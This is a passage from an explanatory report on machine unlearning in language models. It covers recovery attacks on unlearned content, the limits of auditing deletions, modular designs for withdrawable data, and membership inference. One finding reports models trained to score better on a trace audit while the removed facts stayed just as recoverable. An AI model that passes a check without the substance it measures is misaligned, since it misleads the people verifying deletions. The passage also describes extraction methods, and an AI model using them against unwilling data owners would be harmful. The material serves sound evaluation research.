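Whether unlearned content returns also depends heavily on the method's settings. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, took models that had unlearned a tenth of the TOFU authors, trained them again on some of the forgotten authors, and asked about the other forgotten authors. With one group of RMU settings, 69.5 per cent of the forgotten answers came back, and with another, none did. For gradient ascent with a retain term, the figures were 80.0 and 2.5 per cent. Unlearned content therefore does not always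 return, but a company that reports only that it used RMU has told the teacher very little about whether the removed material could come back.

Song and colleagues also looked for traces inside 398 publicly available models that had unlearned these authors. When a model didn't output an author's name, they translated the numbers in its middle layers into words and checked whether part of the name was among the top ten. In 85 per cent of the models, the name turned up more often than in a retrained model. NPO had the lowest figure of the eight methods, at 46 per cent.

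Models with more of these traces tended to recover more facts after further training, though the traces didn't predict which facts would return. When Song and colleagues trained models specifically to have fewer traces, the trace score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of answers that came back rose from 28.3 to 38.7 per cent. The models had learned to do better on the audit without the facts becoming harder to recover. Developers who want a reliable result should therefore keep at least one test out of the unlearning process.

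Compressing a model can accidentally undo unlearning. Companies often store weights at lower precision, a step called quantisation, so that a model runs on cheaper hardware. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, and the company then rounds every weight to the nearest 0.1. Both values become 0.5, so the change is lost. Unlearning methods are prone to this because they keep their changes small to protect the model's other abilities. Song and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which lower precision alone restored much of the unlearned content, but in a test on invented personal details, described below, it recovered little by itself. The company can deal with this fairly easily by testing the compressed model it releases.

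Asking repeatedly also works. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, score the most revealing of *k* answers to the same question:

leak@k = expected value of the highest score among *k* answers

Small risks add up over many answers, as they do for an assistant with many visitors. A model with a 1 per cent chance of revealing D's contents in one answer has a 47 per cent chance of revealing them at least once in 64 answers and a 72 per cent chance in 128. Leakage rose sharply with *k* for almost every method on TOFU, on the news part of MUSE and on a test of hazardous knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues' method searches for leaks during unlearning and adds them to the forget set. It leaked almost nothing in 128 answers on TOFU, though that test closely resembles what the method trains against.

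One of their examples shows why such counts need a control. One MUSE question is which number will replace 666 on the bus route to Hel, in Poland. Models unlearned with three methods gave the right answer, 669, at least once in 64 attempts, but so did the retrained model, which was never trained on the article about the change. The retrained model may have guessed a nearby number, or the underlying model may have learned the story from another source.

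The clearest evidence that information remains after unlearning comes from output probabilities. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, trained DeepSeek 7B and Qwen3 8B on the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people, then made the models unlearn some of these details. After gradient ascent with a retain term, DeepSeek 7B answered questions about the forgotten postcodes with gibberish and received a perfect score for forgetting. But among the letters and digits that could appear in a postcode, the correct ones had become unusually improbable. Hu and colleagues recovered 97 per cent of the postcodes from that pattern alone.

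This is the overshooting problem from the flood example. If a model gives six days of the week about 16 per cent each and Tuesday almost nothing, anyone who sees the probabilities can work out what it was trained to avoid. The 97 per cent score should be read with caution because it counts characters and the forget set had only five people's postcodes. It corresponds to roughly one wrong character in 30. Still, the same procedure recovered nothing from a model retrained without those postcodes, so the information must have been in the unlearned weights.

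Models trained to answer "I don't know" were no safer. The average error in recovering birth years from them fell from 82 to 3 per cent when Hu and colleagues considered only plausible years. The approach worked much less well against NPO, but a wider search still came closer to the true postcodes than random guessing did. These methods require access to the model's probabilities, which anyone who downloads the weights has but customers of a commercial chatbot usually don't.

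### What an observer can establish

In each of these experiments, the researchers picked the forget set. But the teacher wants to know about her own letter, and a company that receives thousands of requests would need a method that works for all of them. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, call the range of requests a method can fulfil its *coverage*. They measured it on a task small enough to retrain a model without each item in turn.

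Each item is a pair of a colour and a shape, such as a red circle, and appears once in the training data. After each deletion, an evaluator judges from samples of the model's output which pair is missing. A pair counts as covered if the evaluator reports it missing at least 90 per cent of the time when it was the deletion target, and at most 5 per cent of the time when any other pair was.

| Method | 16 pairs | 64 pairs | 256 pairs |
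|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the pair | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Best approximate method at each size | 97.9% | 29.2% | 16.5% |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gradient ascent removed the requested pair but disturbed the others so much that the evaluator could report any of them missing. The approximate methods can do better than their results in the table. With more training steps, five of 28 configurations covered all 256 pairs. But a developer could easily stop too early, test a few pairs that happen to work, and conclude that the method is reliable.

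The result about the observer is more worrying for the teacher. Luo and colleagues gave several evaluators the same outputs from the retrained models, where every deletion was exact. Evaluators that counted colours and shapes separately reliably detected none of the 256 deletions, because a missing red circle and a missing red square both lower the count of red things. Evaluators that counted colour-shape pairs detected all 256. The strongest false signal from another deletion was on average 77.5 per cent as strong as the true one with separate counts, and 0.4 per cent as strong with pair counts.

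They also proved a limit. Suppose an observer wants to tell *n* possible deletions apart using *d* independent measurements, and scores each deletion with a weighted sum of those measurements. If no false signal may exceed a fraction ρ of the true one, then

d ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²)

The separate counts amount to 30 independent measurements. For 256 pairs, the formula gives a ρ of at least 17.2 per cent, whatever weights the observer chooses. Someone who wants to check many possible deletions therefore needs to see more of the model, not just score what they already see in a better way. In an experiment with photographs, 7.8 per cent of the deletions became detectable only when the evaluator used more of the model's internal numbers.

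An observer can also mistake a partial removal for a complete one. If the teacher withdraws both C and D and the company removes only D, a test that responds to D's absence may indicate success. Luo and colleagues found that such tests look reliable only if evaluations leave out partial deletions.

This is a toy task, and the limit applies only to weighted sums. But a real observer is in a weaker position than these evaluators, because nobody will retrain a large language model once for every letter to learn what its absence looks like. The company may have removed D properly even if a test fails to detect the removal. The teacher can also learn little about her own letter from a successful test on somebody else's.

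### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues distinguish two goals that researchers often both call unlearning. *Removal* eliminates an item's influence on the weights, which in practice means retraining all or part of the system. *Suppression* makes certain outputs less likely. They class methods that adjust a finished model, such as the three described above, as suppression because these don't guarantee that the item's influence is gone.

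The recovery experiments mostly support them. The RMU models from which nothing was recovered are a partial exception, since they responded to further training as they would if the information had really been removed. But those models withstood one kind of attack, and a different kind might succeed. Without a proof, a developer can say only that nobody has recovered the item yet.

An *output filter* is a program that checks the model's answer before the user sees it and blocks anything that matches a list, such as passages from D. It openly suppresses the material and leaves the weights unchanged. A company can start using one the same day, and anyone can understand what it does. But someone who has a copy of the weights can run the model without the filter, and a paraphrase may get past it. Like a search for copies before training, the filter also needs the letter or a fingerprint of it,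 even if the teacher has refused storage.

Even perfect retraining can leave a fact from the removed item in the model. Retraining without the letter removes what the model learned from it, but if the local newspaper also reported that the flood reached the mill on Tuesday, the model can still give the date. This is a complete success under the formal definition, which requires only that the model match one that never trained on the letter.

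Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data has no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, yet the model can draw something very like him, apparently because people had shared their own photographs from Disney World.

Inference is even harder to prevent. Suppose a company retrains its model without letter C, which mentions the illness of the teacher's sister. A user who types in the sister's age, town and medication may still get her diagnosis, because the model has learned from other patients which illnesses go with which drugs. Deleting C could not prevent that. The forget set would also have to include any summaries or study questions that the old model wrote from C and the company added to its training data.

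A forget set can be too large. To be sure that no model could reveal the sister's illness, a company might have to remove everything about that illness, which would make the model useless to other patients. Someone has to decide what the forget set includes, and Bogen and colleagues doubt that an algorithm can. They ask, for instance, whether a request to remove one person's photographs should cover family pictures, or pictures in which that person is in the background.

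### Where suppression is enough

Whether suppression is good enough depends on what the teacher objects to. If letter C was included in the training data although she refused, hiding it from users doesn't fix that. Bogen and colleagues likewise argue that suppressing outputs containing personal data may be no remedy when the problem is a lack of consent. Only removal would undo the use, though it can't change the fact that the letter was used without her consent.

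Many people would be content with less. The teacher might be happy for models to learn from D but object to one reproducing it for strangers. NPO or a filter could stop most of those reproductions. Her sister might likewise care only that nobody learns about her illness from a chatbot.

Suppressing information without deleting it has a legal precedent. According to Bogen and colleagues, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2019 that Google had to keep certain results out of searches made in the EU, but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. They expect that courts would judge suppression in AI models by whether the effort was reasonable, including how hard the information is to extract afterwards.

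It is less clear whether this would satisfy the Munich court, which ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing song lyrics in its models, not just in ChatGPT's answers. A filter wouldn't change the weights. Unlearning would, but if harmless further training brings the lyrics back, it is hard to argue that unlearning had removed them from the weights.

Suppression is most convincing when the company runs the model on its own servers, hides the model's output probabilities and limits how often someone can repeat a question. Most of the recovery methods above are then difficult or impossible for outsiders. If the company publishes the weights, a filter gives no protection, and unlearning lasts only until somebody trains the model further in a way that reverses it. A company that intends to publish its weights therefore has much more reason to get the forget set right before training.

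Suppression makes sense as a stopgap. AI companies regularly train new models, and leaving D out of the next one takes almost no work compared with retraining the old one. This removes D exactly, as long as the developer starts from fresh weights, finds the copies and doesn't train on text the old model wrote about the letter. Until then, the company can use a filter and unlearning together, and it should tell the teacher that the old model still has traces of her letter and when that model will be withdrawn.

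## Designs that keep items outside the shared weights

Unlearning is hard because training mixes letter D's effect on the weights with the effects of every other item. Some researchers try to prevent this mixing by deciding before training where each item's contribution will be stored. It can be stored in a database that the model retrieves from while generating text, where the operator can delete the entry, or in a separate block of weights that the operator can remove.

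### SILO: restricted text in a datastore

In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) sorted their data by legal risk. They trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on only public-domain text and permissively licensed software. They put riskier material, such as copyrighted books, news and private emails, in a *datastore* that the model uses only when it produces text.

The datastore has an entry for every token of the restricted text. Each entry consists of the token and a list of numbers representing the words before it. When the model is about to choose its next token, the software finds entries with similar preceding words and notes which tokens followed them. It then mixes two sets of probabilities:

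P(next token) = λ × P(from the weights) + (1 − λ) × P(from the datastore)

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose letter C is in the datastore and the model has written "The flood reached the mill on". The weights alone might give "Tuesday" a probability of 14 per cent, and the closest entries, mostly from C, might give it 90 per cent. With λ at 0.5, the combined probability is 52 per cent. If the society deletes C's entries, the letter can't affect any later prediction.

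This fits the teacher's permission for letter C very well, since she allows the society to store the letter and have a model write from it, but not to train on it. It wouldn't suit letter B, because the model still composes new text.

Min and colleagues measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. On eight kinds of text that the permitted training data covered poorly or not at all, the datastore lowered average perplexity from 19.0 to 12.0. Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on restricted text, scored 11.3, so the datastore closed about 90 per cent of the gap. Placing retrieved passages in the model's input, as ordinary retrieval-augmented generation does, lowered perplexity only to 16.9. Results varied a lot by type of text. SILO beat Pythia on news (8.0 against 12.0) but was well behind on books (17.4 against 12.6).

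The comparison somewhat favours SILO, because it had a datastore of the same kind of text for each test, and a datastore improves Pythia too. Datastores also need a lot of storage, with up to a billion entries of 2,048 numbers each, or about two trillion numbers before compression, for a model with 1.3 billion weights.

### Leaving only the facts out

Limited-memory language models try to keep less out of the weights. They train on the whole text but look up its facts in a database. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, built the first ones. ("Limited memory" later replaced "large memory" in the name.)

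They first had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents, then trained a smaller model to do the same for a Wikipedia collection of about 3 billion tokens. This produced 54.6 million database entries, each with an entity, a relation and a value. The entry from letter D might be:

(the flood, day it reached the mill) → Tuesday

The annotating model also inserts a lookup next to the fact in the training text. The lookup contains the entity, the relation and the value that the database would return. The new model trains on the entity and relation like any other text, so it learns when to write a lookup and which entity and relation to put in it. But the loss leaves out the returned value, so the model gets no direct training in recalling "Tuesday" there. When the finished model writes a lookup, ordinary software finds the database entry closest in meaning and inserts its value, and the model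 continues from there.

Deleting an entry is meant to delete the fact it holds. If the society deletes the entry, the model should still look up the day but find no answer.

Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, loosened the format. A fact can now be any short stretch of text, and the document keeps its original wording apart from markers around each fact. The loss for predicting text is

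loss = −Σ ln P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens), summed over the tokens outside marked facts

This resembles the goldfish loss, but it leaves tokens out because they state a fact, whereas the goldfish loss picks them by a hash.

The model also no longer puts its request into words. It outputs a marker where a fact belongs, and the software uses the list of numbers that the model's last layer computed at that point to search the database. To train this search, Feldman and colleagues paired every fact with a question, such as "On what day did the flood reach the mill?", and added a second loss:

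lookup loss = −ln [exp(f · q / τ) / Σ exp(f · qₖ / τ)]

Here f is the list of numbers at the marker, q is the list for the matching question, and the sum covers all the questions in the batch. The dot is the multiply-and-add similarity score from ordinary retrieval, and τ is a constant. The loss falls as f becomes more similar to its own question than to the others. (The full version also compares each question with all the facts.)

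Each database entry is linked to its source document, so the society could withdraw D by deleting every entry that came from it, without listing the facts in the letter.

### What remains with retrieval switched off

Both teams tested deletion on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. After they deleted the entries for the authors to be forgotten, the statistical test showed no clear difference from a model that had never had those entries (p above 0.05), and the model's other abilities did not decline. Those abilities did decline with NPO, the unlearning method used for comparison.

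Feldman and colleagues also blocked the lookup markers, which forced the model to answer from its weights. These are the results for their models with 360 million weights, trained on 90 billion tokens of web text:

| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM, retrieval off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA (lesser-known subjects) | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
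| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| T-REx (completing a factual statement) | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| FactScore (accuracy of biographies) | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

The database supplies most of the facts, and it lets a very small model answer factual questions surprisingly well. The model scores about the same on SimpleQA as GPT-4o mini, a commercial model from 2024. But with retrieval off, its scores stay above zero, and on FactScore it still does better than the ordinary model.

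Some of these correct answers are probably guesses. One T-REx statement has to be completed with the profession of an Indian man born in 1968, and a model could guess the answer, "actor", without knowing anything about him. But the model completed a third of the T-REx statements from its weights alone, and guessing may not explain all of those. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern and acknowledge that some factual knowledge remains in the weights.

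### Auditing a deletion

A correct answer after a deletion could come from the weights or from another database entry. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, separated these by asking about each fact under three conditions:

- the full database, with retrieval on
- the fact's entry deleted, along with any versions under other names, with retrieval on
- the same entries deleted, with retrieval off

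If the model answers correctly in the last condition, they count the fact as leakage from the weights. If it answers correctly only with retrieval on, another entry must have helped. They ran 12,228 such deletions on Zhao and colleagues' released model, using the model's own database and twelve small ones built to make deletion harder.

| Database | What it contains | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion, retrieval on |
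|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 54.6 million entries from Wikipedia | about 46% | 0.7% |
| Base | Plain facts | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Alias | Facts stored under other names | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Collision | Similar facts with different answers | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Noise | Other entries with the same answer | about 33% | 13.6% |

Leakage from the weights was only 0.11 per cent, or about 13 facts. Nearly all the other correct answers came from neighbouring entries. For example, after Raeesi and Roed deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, the search found another entry giving Washington, D.C. as the seat of government, and the model answered correctly.

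The deletion was less effective than the 13.6 per cent suggests, because the model had answered only about a third of those questions correctly beforehand. The number of correct answers therefore fell by only about 60 per cent. However, the search settings made correct answers after the deletion more likely, because the software returned the closest entry even when none was similar enough to the request. A stricter search that returned nothing in those cases would probably leave fewer correct answers.

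The 0.11 per cent figure probably understates how much the weights contain. In the audit's example of leakage, the lookup returned "unknown" when retrieval was off, and a model trained to rely on lookups will tend to repeat that answer. Feldman and colleagues prevented lookups altogether, and their model answered many more questions from its weights. The two teams used different models and questions, so the comparison is not conclusive, but an audit should try both ways of switching retrieval off.

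Whether a neighbouring entry that survives deletion counts as a failure depends on what the teacher asked for. If she withdrew letter D, an entry from the local newspaper that gives the same day should stay, just as it would after retraining. If D gives the day twice in different words, both entries should go, and deleting by source would remove them. But if her sister wants nobody to learn about her illness, someone has to find and delete every entry that reveals it. Raeesi and Roed suggest also deleting entries that closely resemble the target, though this would remove some that should stay.

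### The wording still shapes the weights

Limited-memory models don't solve the problem of letter C, because they also train on the text used to build the database. In "The flood reached the mill on Tuesday", the loss leaves out "Tuesday" but includes the rest of the sentence. If C says "she has been so tired since the treatment began", the software that marks facts may find no name, date or place, and the model then trains on the whole sentence.

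The model also reads the marked facts when it predicts the words after them. If C goes on to say that the flood ruined the weekly market, which everyone in town knows is on Tuesdays, the model could learn the day indirectly. The annotating models are trained on a sample of the documents, so a letter in that sample changes their weights too.

Even if the model retains few of the letter's facts, this is still training on C, which the teacher refused. Deleting C's entries afterwards doesn't undo the training.

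Applying SILO's rule to the newer design would get round this. Feldman and colleagues can add documents to the database after training, without changing the weights, by marking the facts and running the model over the text. The society could train on permitted letters only and then add entries from C. This would need her permission for storage and summarisation, which the society has.

### FlexOlmo: a module for each data owner

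A publisher may be willing to have a model trained on its archive, but only if it can withdraw the archive later. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model designed for this situation, which is a *mixture of experts*. Each layer of an ordinary language model has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens (words or pieces of words), and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward part with several parallel ones, the *experts*, and a *router* chooses a few of them for each token.

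In FlexOlmo, one expert comes from public data and each of the others from one owner's data. The output of a layer's experts is

y = Σ softmax(r(x))ᵢ × Mᵢ(x), summed over the k experts with the highest scores

r(x) = W x

where x is the list of numbers representing the current token, Mᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and W is a table with one row per expert. Multiplying a row by x gives that expert's score, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. With only two experts, a score of 1 for the public expert and 2 for a newspaper's expert would give them shares of 27 and 73 per cent. To withdraw the newspaper's archive, the operator deletes its expert and its row of W.

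Getting separately trained experts to work together is difficult. Shi and colleagues first trained a public model with 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens. Each owner then receives a copy and adds a second expert, which starts out identical to the public one. The owner trains only the new expert and its row of W, while the public expert and the attention weights stay frozen, so every new expert learns to work alongside the same public model. Without this step, the average score in one test fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

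An owner has to hand over only the finished expert, not the data. This would suit letter E, for which the teacher allowed training but refused storage, if she or someone she trusted could do the training. But her letter is much too small to train an expert on. Each owner in the experiment trained on 50 billion tokens, or about 75 million letters of 500 words.

Shi and colleagues simulated seven data owners, with datasets such as news, computer code and Reddit posts. They report an average relative gain of 41 per cent over the public model, but the averages in their tables give smaller gains. With all seven datasets, the score rises from 42.4 to 52.4, or 24 per cent. In a smaller experiment with three datasets, it rises from 36.9 to 47.8, or 30 per cent. Much of the gain comes from mathematics and code, where the public model did very poorly.

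### How complete is the removal?

When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on unrelated tasks. This shows that the operator can remove a module without breaking the rest. The test gives little evidence about whether the news articles are gone, because it scored the quality of the writing, and the public model alone already scored 76.0, compared with 80.7 for the full model.

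The design itself provides a better argument that removal works, because deleting the newspaper's expert and its row of W entirely removes the archive's influence if no other weights were trained on the archive. The same reasoning applies to SISA, which also trains separate models on separate data.

One exception arises because Shi and colleagues optionally fine-tune the router after combining the experts, using public documents chosen because they resemble each owner's data. The archive therefore affects which documents the router trains on, and that choice could leave a trace in the other rows of W. Skipping this step, or repeating it after a withdrawal, avoids the problem, though skipping it lowers the average by about one point, to 51.3. Copies are a larger concern, as they are for any training set. Shi and colleagues used a classifier to separate news from the public data, and any article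 it missed would still be in the public model's training data.

An expert can also reveal its training data while it is in use. Shi and colleagues gave the model the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from the mathematics dataset and generated ten 256-token continuations for each document. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90 per cent similar to the original.

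| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, no training on the mathematics data | 0.1% |
| Ordinary model further trained on the mathematics data | 1.6% |
| FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert | 0.7% |

The public model's 0.1 per cent is effectively a false-positive rate, since it reflects text that is predictable anyway. FlexOlmo's rate corresponds to about 70 documents in 10,000. Shi and colleagues think these rates are probably an upper bound for their datasets, because the tested dataset was the smallest and its expert trained on it three times. But a determined attacker could make far more than ten attempts per document. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of private data train their experts with differential privacy.

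Withdrawal also depends on who has copies of the expert. A company that runs FlexOlmo on its own servers can delete an expert from all of them at once. But the released version is free to download, and only the person who has a downloaded copy can delete an expert from it.

### Smaller modules and looser ones

A full-sized FlexOlmo expert has 4.33 billion weights, so a model with hundreds of owners would be enormous. Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexMoRE*, shrank the experts by storing only an approximation of how each differs from the public one:

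W_owner ≈ W_public + B × A

B and A are narrow tables of numbers, and their shared dimension is called the *rank*. A full table of 4,000 by 11,000 has 44 million numbers, while B and A together have 240,000 at rank 16.

The best version had 10.75 billion weights, compared with 33.27 billion for the FlexOlmo model it came from, and scored slightly higher on average (47.18 against 45.46). The mathematics expert needed a high rank, but the news expert worked best at rank 1, which is about 1.5 million weights. Pirchert and colleagues chose that rank using multiple-choice tests, which hardly depend on a news archive, and an expert that small can't retain much of an archive. The main benefit for consent is that small experts make it practical for an operator to keep a separate module for each archive or publisher. But they made the small experts by compressing finished large ones, so they haven't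 yet shown that an owner with little data could train one directly.

Other modular designs make withdrawal harder. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, applied the idea to the later stages of training, when a model learns to follow instructions and use tools. Keeping the shared weights frozen hurt performance at this stage, so they let each expert's training change some of them and then averaged the results. The combined model scored 49.1, close to the 50.5 scored by a model retrained on all the data. But if the operator deletes only the mathematics expert, the mathematics data still influences the averaged weights. To remove that influence, the operator would have to keep each expert's copy of those weights, average them again without the mathematics copy and retrain the router.

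*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) lets the experts specialise by themselves. During training, all the words of a document have to use experts from the same limited pool, so the experts come to specialise in topics such as health or politics. An operator can keep only a quarter of the experts for a given subject and lose about one percentage point of performance. This saves memory, but it doesn't help a newspaper that wants to withdraw its articles. Those on health and politics will have trained different experts, each of which also trained on other people's articles, so no data owner has a separate module that the operator could remove.

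### Switching off a single article

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, tried to make single items removable from a single model trained on everything. They changed the feed-forward part of each layer, which computes a list of intermediate numbers called neurons. In their model, 500 neurons are active for every text, and another 8,000 are "sinks". A random-number generator seeded with each Wikipedia article's title assigns that article a fixed set of 100 sinks.

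If a fact appears in only one article, both the shared neurons and that article's sinks start to learn it. The sinks learn it first because training on other articles constantly changes the shared neurons but disturbs the sinks much less. The loss on the fact then falls, leaving little for the shared neurons to learn from it. Facts that appear in many articles end up in the shared neurons.

Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on about 6 million articles. To remove an article, they switched off its sinks and used those of the most similar article instead. Facts found only in the removed article largely disappeared, unless a model retrained without it could also infer them. Facts shared with other articles remained. Gradient ascent and NPO, in contrast, damaged the shared facts about as fast as the unique ones.

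The results also held up against attempts to bring the material back. In a second experiment with the Harry Potter books, further training on part of the books reversed NPO's unlearning within ten steps. With the books' sinks off, the new model relearned the books no faster than a model that had never been trained on them.

This is about as close as anyone has come to what the teacher wants for letter D. However, the shared neurons do train on D, so experiments support removal but don't prove it. The developer has to define the items before training, and how to handle a request that doesn't match one of them remains unsolved. In the experiments, the model was also told which article's sinks to use, whereas a working assistant would have to infer this from the question.

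Switching off the sinks doesn't delete anything either. Anyone with the weights and the article's title can work out which neurons to switch back on. Ghosal and colleagues mention that an operator can permanently set those neurons' weights to zero, but each sink neuron serves about 75,000 articles. Every permanent removal takes out one-eightieth of the pool, so after K removals the share lost is

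1 − (1 − 1/80)^K

Half the pool would be gone after about 55 removals. Switching off the sinks may be good enough for a company that keeps its weights private, but if the company publishes them, it suppresses the items rather than removing them.

### Comparing what a person can withdraw

| Design | Smallest unit someone can withdraw | Strength of the guarantee | Cost in ability | Largest model tested |
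|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | One item, by retraining from scratch | Exact | None, but each withdrawal takes a full training run | Leading commercial models |
| SILO | One item or part of one | Exact, because the weights never trained on it | Perplexity of 12.0 against 11.3 | 1.3 billion weights |
| Limited-memory models | One fact | Exact for the database, experimental for the weights | None found on language tests, and better factual recall | 382 million weights |
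| FlexOlmo | One owner's dataset | Exact, if the router hasn't trained on data chosen to resemble it | Average of 47.8 against 51.5 | 37 billion weights |
| Sink neurons | One item defined before training | Experimental | None found | 1 billion weights |

All the exact guarantees assume that the training data contains no other copy of the item. FlexOlmo's loss in score was measured in the experiment with three owners' datasets, against a mixture of experts trained on the same data without restrictions. The unrestricted model used about twice as much computation as FlexOlmo, and scored only 46.3 when limited to the same amount. A version of FlexOlmo with three experts scored 52.8, compared with 49.8 for OLMo 2 7B, an ordinary model with the same training budget, but needed 2.5 times as much computation to produce an answer.

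None of these designs meets all of the teacher's needs. SILO has the strongest guarantee for a single letter, but only because its weights are not trained on it, so she may as well refuse training. If she wants models to learn from D and still be able to withdraw it, she must choose between a dataset-sized module, which the society would have to retrain without her letter, and sink neurons, which come without a proof.

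Shi and colleagues tested FlexOlmo with up to 37 billion weights, but researchers have tested only much smaller models with the designs that work for single items or facts. Small models memorise less, so it is uncertain whether facts would stay in the sinks or the database in a model a hundred times larger.

There seems to be no public evidence that any leading commercial model uses these designs for withdrawal. *Modular LLMs at scale*, a July 2026 post from Ai2, the institute behind FlexOlmo, mentions no commercial model. It describes one outside project that builds on FlexOlmo, Danish Foundation Models, whose researchers developed FlexMoRE. The project's members hope to involve hospitals and public bodies that can't share their data. Many large models, such as DeepSeek-V3, are mixtures of experts, but developers normally train all the experts together on the same data, so deleting one wouldn't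 withdraw anybody's letters.

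## Testing from outside whether an item was used in training

Suppose the teacher asks a commercial chatbot when the flood reached the mill, and it gives the right day. Letter C mentions the day, and she refused to let anyone train a model on that letter. She suspects the company did so anyway, but she can't see its training data. She can only query the model and, where the company allows it, look at the probabilities the model assigns to its answers.

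### Where a correct answer can come from

The chatbot may have looked up C on the society's website while answering. That is retrieval and summarisation, and she allows both. The company may also have trained the model on C, or on another text that gives the day, such as a newspaper report. Or the model may have guessed, and a guess at the day of the week is right about one time in seven.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) cites authors who sued OpenAI and offered ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books as evidence that it had been trained on them. A model could summarise the books after training only on web pages about them, such as their Wikipedia entries.

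To rule out retrieval, the teacher can ask again with web search switched off, in a new conversation and without any memory feature. She should choose a detail that is hard to guess and leave the answer out of her question. If the model now gets it wrong, the earlier answer probably came from a search. If it keeps getting it right, the detail is probably in the weights. She has to trust that the switch turns off every kind of lookup, unless the weights are public and she can run the model offline.

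The society can also plant text, such as a random reference code that it adds to the page with letter C and replaces with a different code six months later. A chatbot that gives the new code the day after the change must have looked up the page, because its weights are older than the code. If a model gives the old code with search off, the company probably trained on an earlier copy of the page. The society can also look for the chatbot's visits in its server logs, as Chen and colleagues did, but the logs may not show a new visit if the company answers from a saved copy.

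Planted text is good at revealing retrieval but much less sensitive to training, because a model seldom repeats text word for word after training on it once. Tests for training therefore look for smaller changes in the model's probabilities.

### Scoring a letter

*Membership inference* is a statistical test of whether an item was in a model's training data. The idea goes back to *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016), which studied models that sort items into categories. A second model was trained to recognise how the first model's predictions differ between items the first was trained on and items it wasn't. For a language model, the simplest score is the item's average loss with the sign reversed, so text gets a higher score when the model assigns it a higher probability.

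Training on letter C raises this score, but a letter full of stock phrases also scores high. Testers can correct for this with a *reference model*, a similar model that never trained on C:

difference = score under the tested model − score under the reference model

If C is merely predictable, both models give it a high score and the difference is small. A more thorough method, called LiRA, uses many reference models, some trained with C and some without. It then compares how likely the tested model's score would be in each group:

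ratio = P(score | trained with C) / P(score | trained without C)

The tester also needs a threshold, chosen to give a fixed false-positive rate such as 1 per cent. The detection rate is the share of letters used in training that score above the threshold. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, random guessing would detect 1 per cent of them. Researchers often also report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen item used in training scores higher than a randomly chosen item that was not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

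### Why the test is weak on large language models

Early tests seemed to work better than they did. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as the trained items and articles from 2023 onwards as the untrained ones. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a program that only counted words, with no access to the model, detected 94.7 per cent of the trained articles at a 5 per cent false-positive rate. This beat the best published test, so the benchmark mostly measured whether a test could tell old articles from new ones.

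Wang and colleagues avoided this by using a copy of the model saved partway through training, when it had been trained on only some of the items. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the items used before that point shouldn't differ systematically from the later ones in any other way. On five Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights, none of six published tests had an AUC significantly above 0.5.

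None of those six tests uses reference models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 of them to find out how much they help. LiRA, which uses reference models, beat guessing (an AUC of 0.5), but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions and was only 0.553 for the largest model, which had about a billion weights. The random order of the training data also partly determined which items LiRA detected.

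*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest evidence. Ai2 publishes the training data for its OLMo 2 models and the order in which the models train on it. Banaei and colleagues repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training for the one-billion-weight version, swapping in some documents of their own. These came from 7,814 pairs of similar documents, and a coin flip decided which document of each pair went in. Ai2's original model was a nearly ideal reference because its training data was otherwise the same.

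For documents that the model saw only once, training raised the probability of each token by about 2 per cent on average, for example from 20 to 20.4 per cent. In 85.4 per cent of pairs, the inserted document gained more than its untrained partner. But the gains of the untrained documents varied by more than this average effect, so a single threshold couldn't separate the two groups. The test detected 3.8 per cent of the inserted documents at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, and 0.19 per cent at a 0.1 per cent rate.

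Banaei and colleagues raised the first figure to 8.8 per cent by adjusting for how much the score varied within each document. Adding a separate threshold for each type of document raised it to 31.4 per cent. Short question-and-answer posts were the easiest to detect, and long scientific papers were hard. A short letter might be closer to the posts, but to test it the teacher would need a suitable reference model and many comparable letters.

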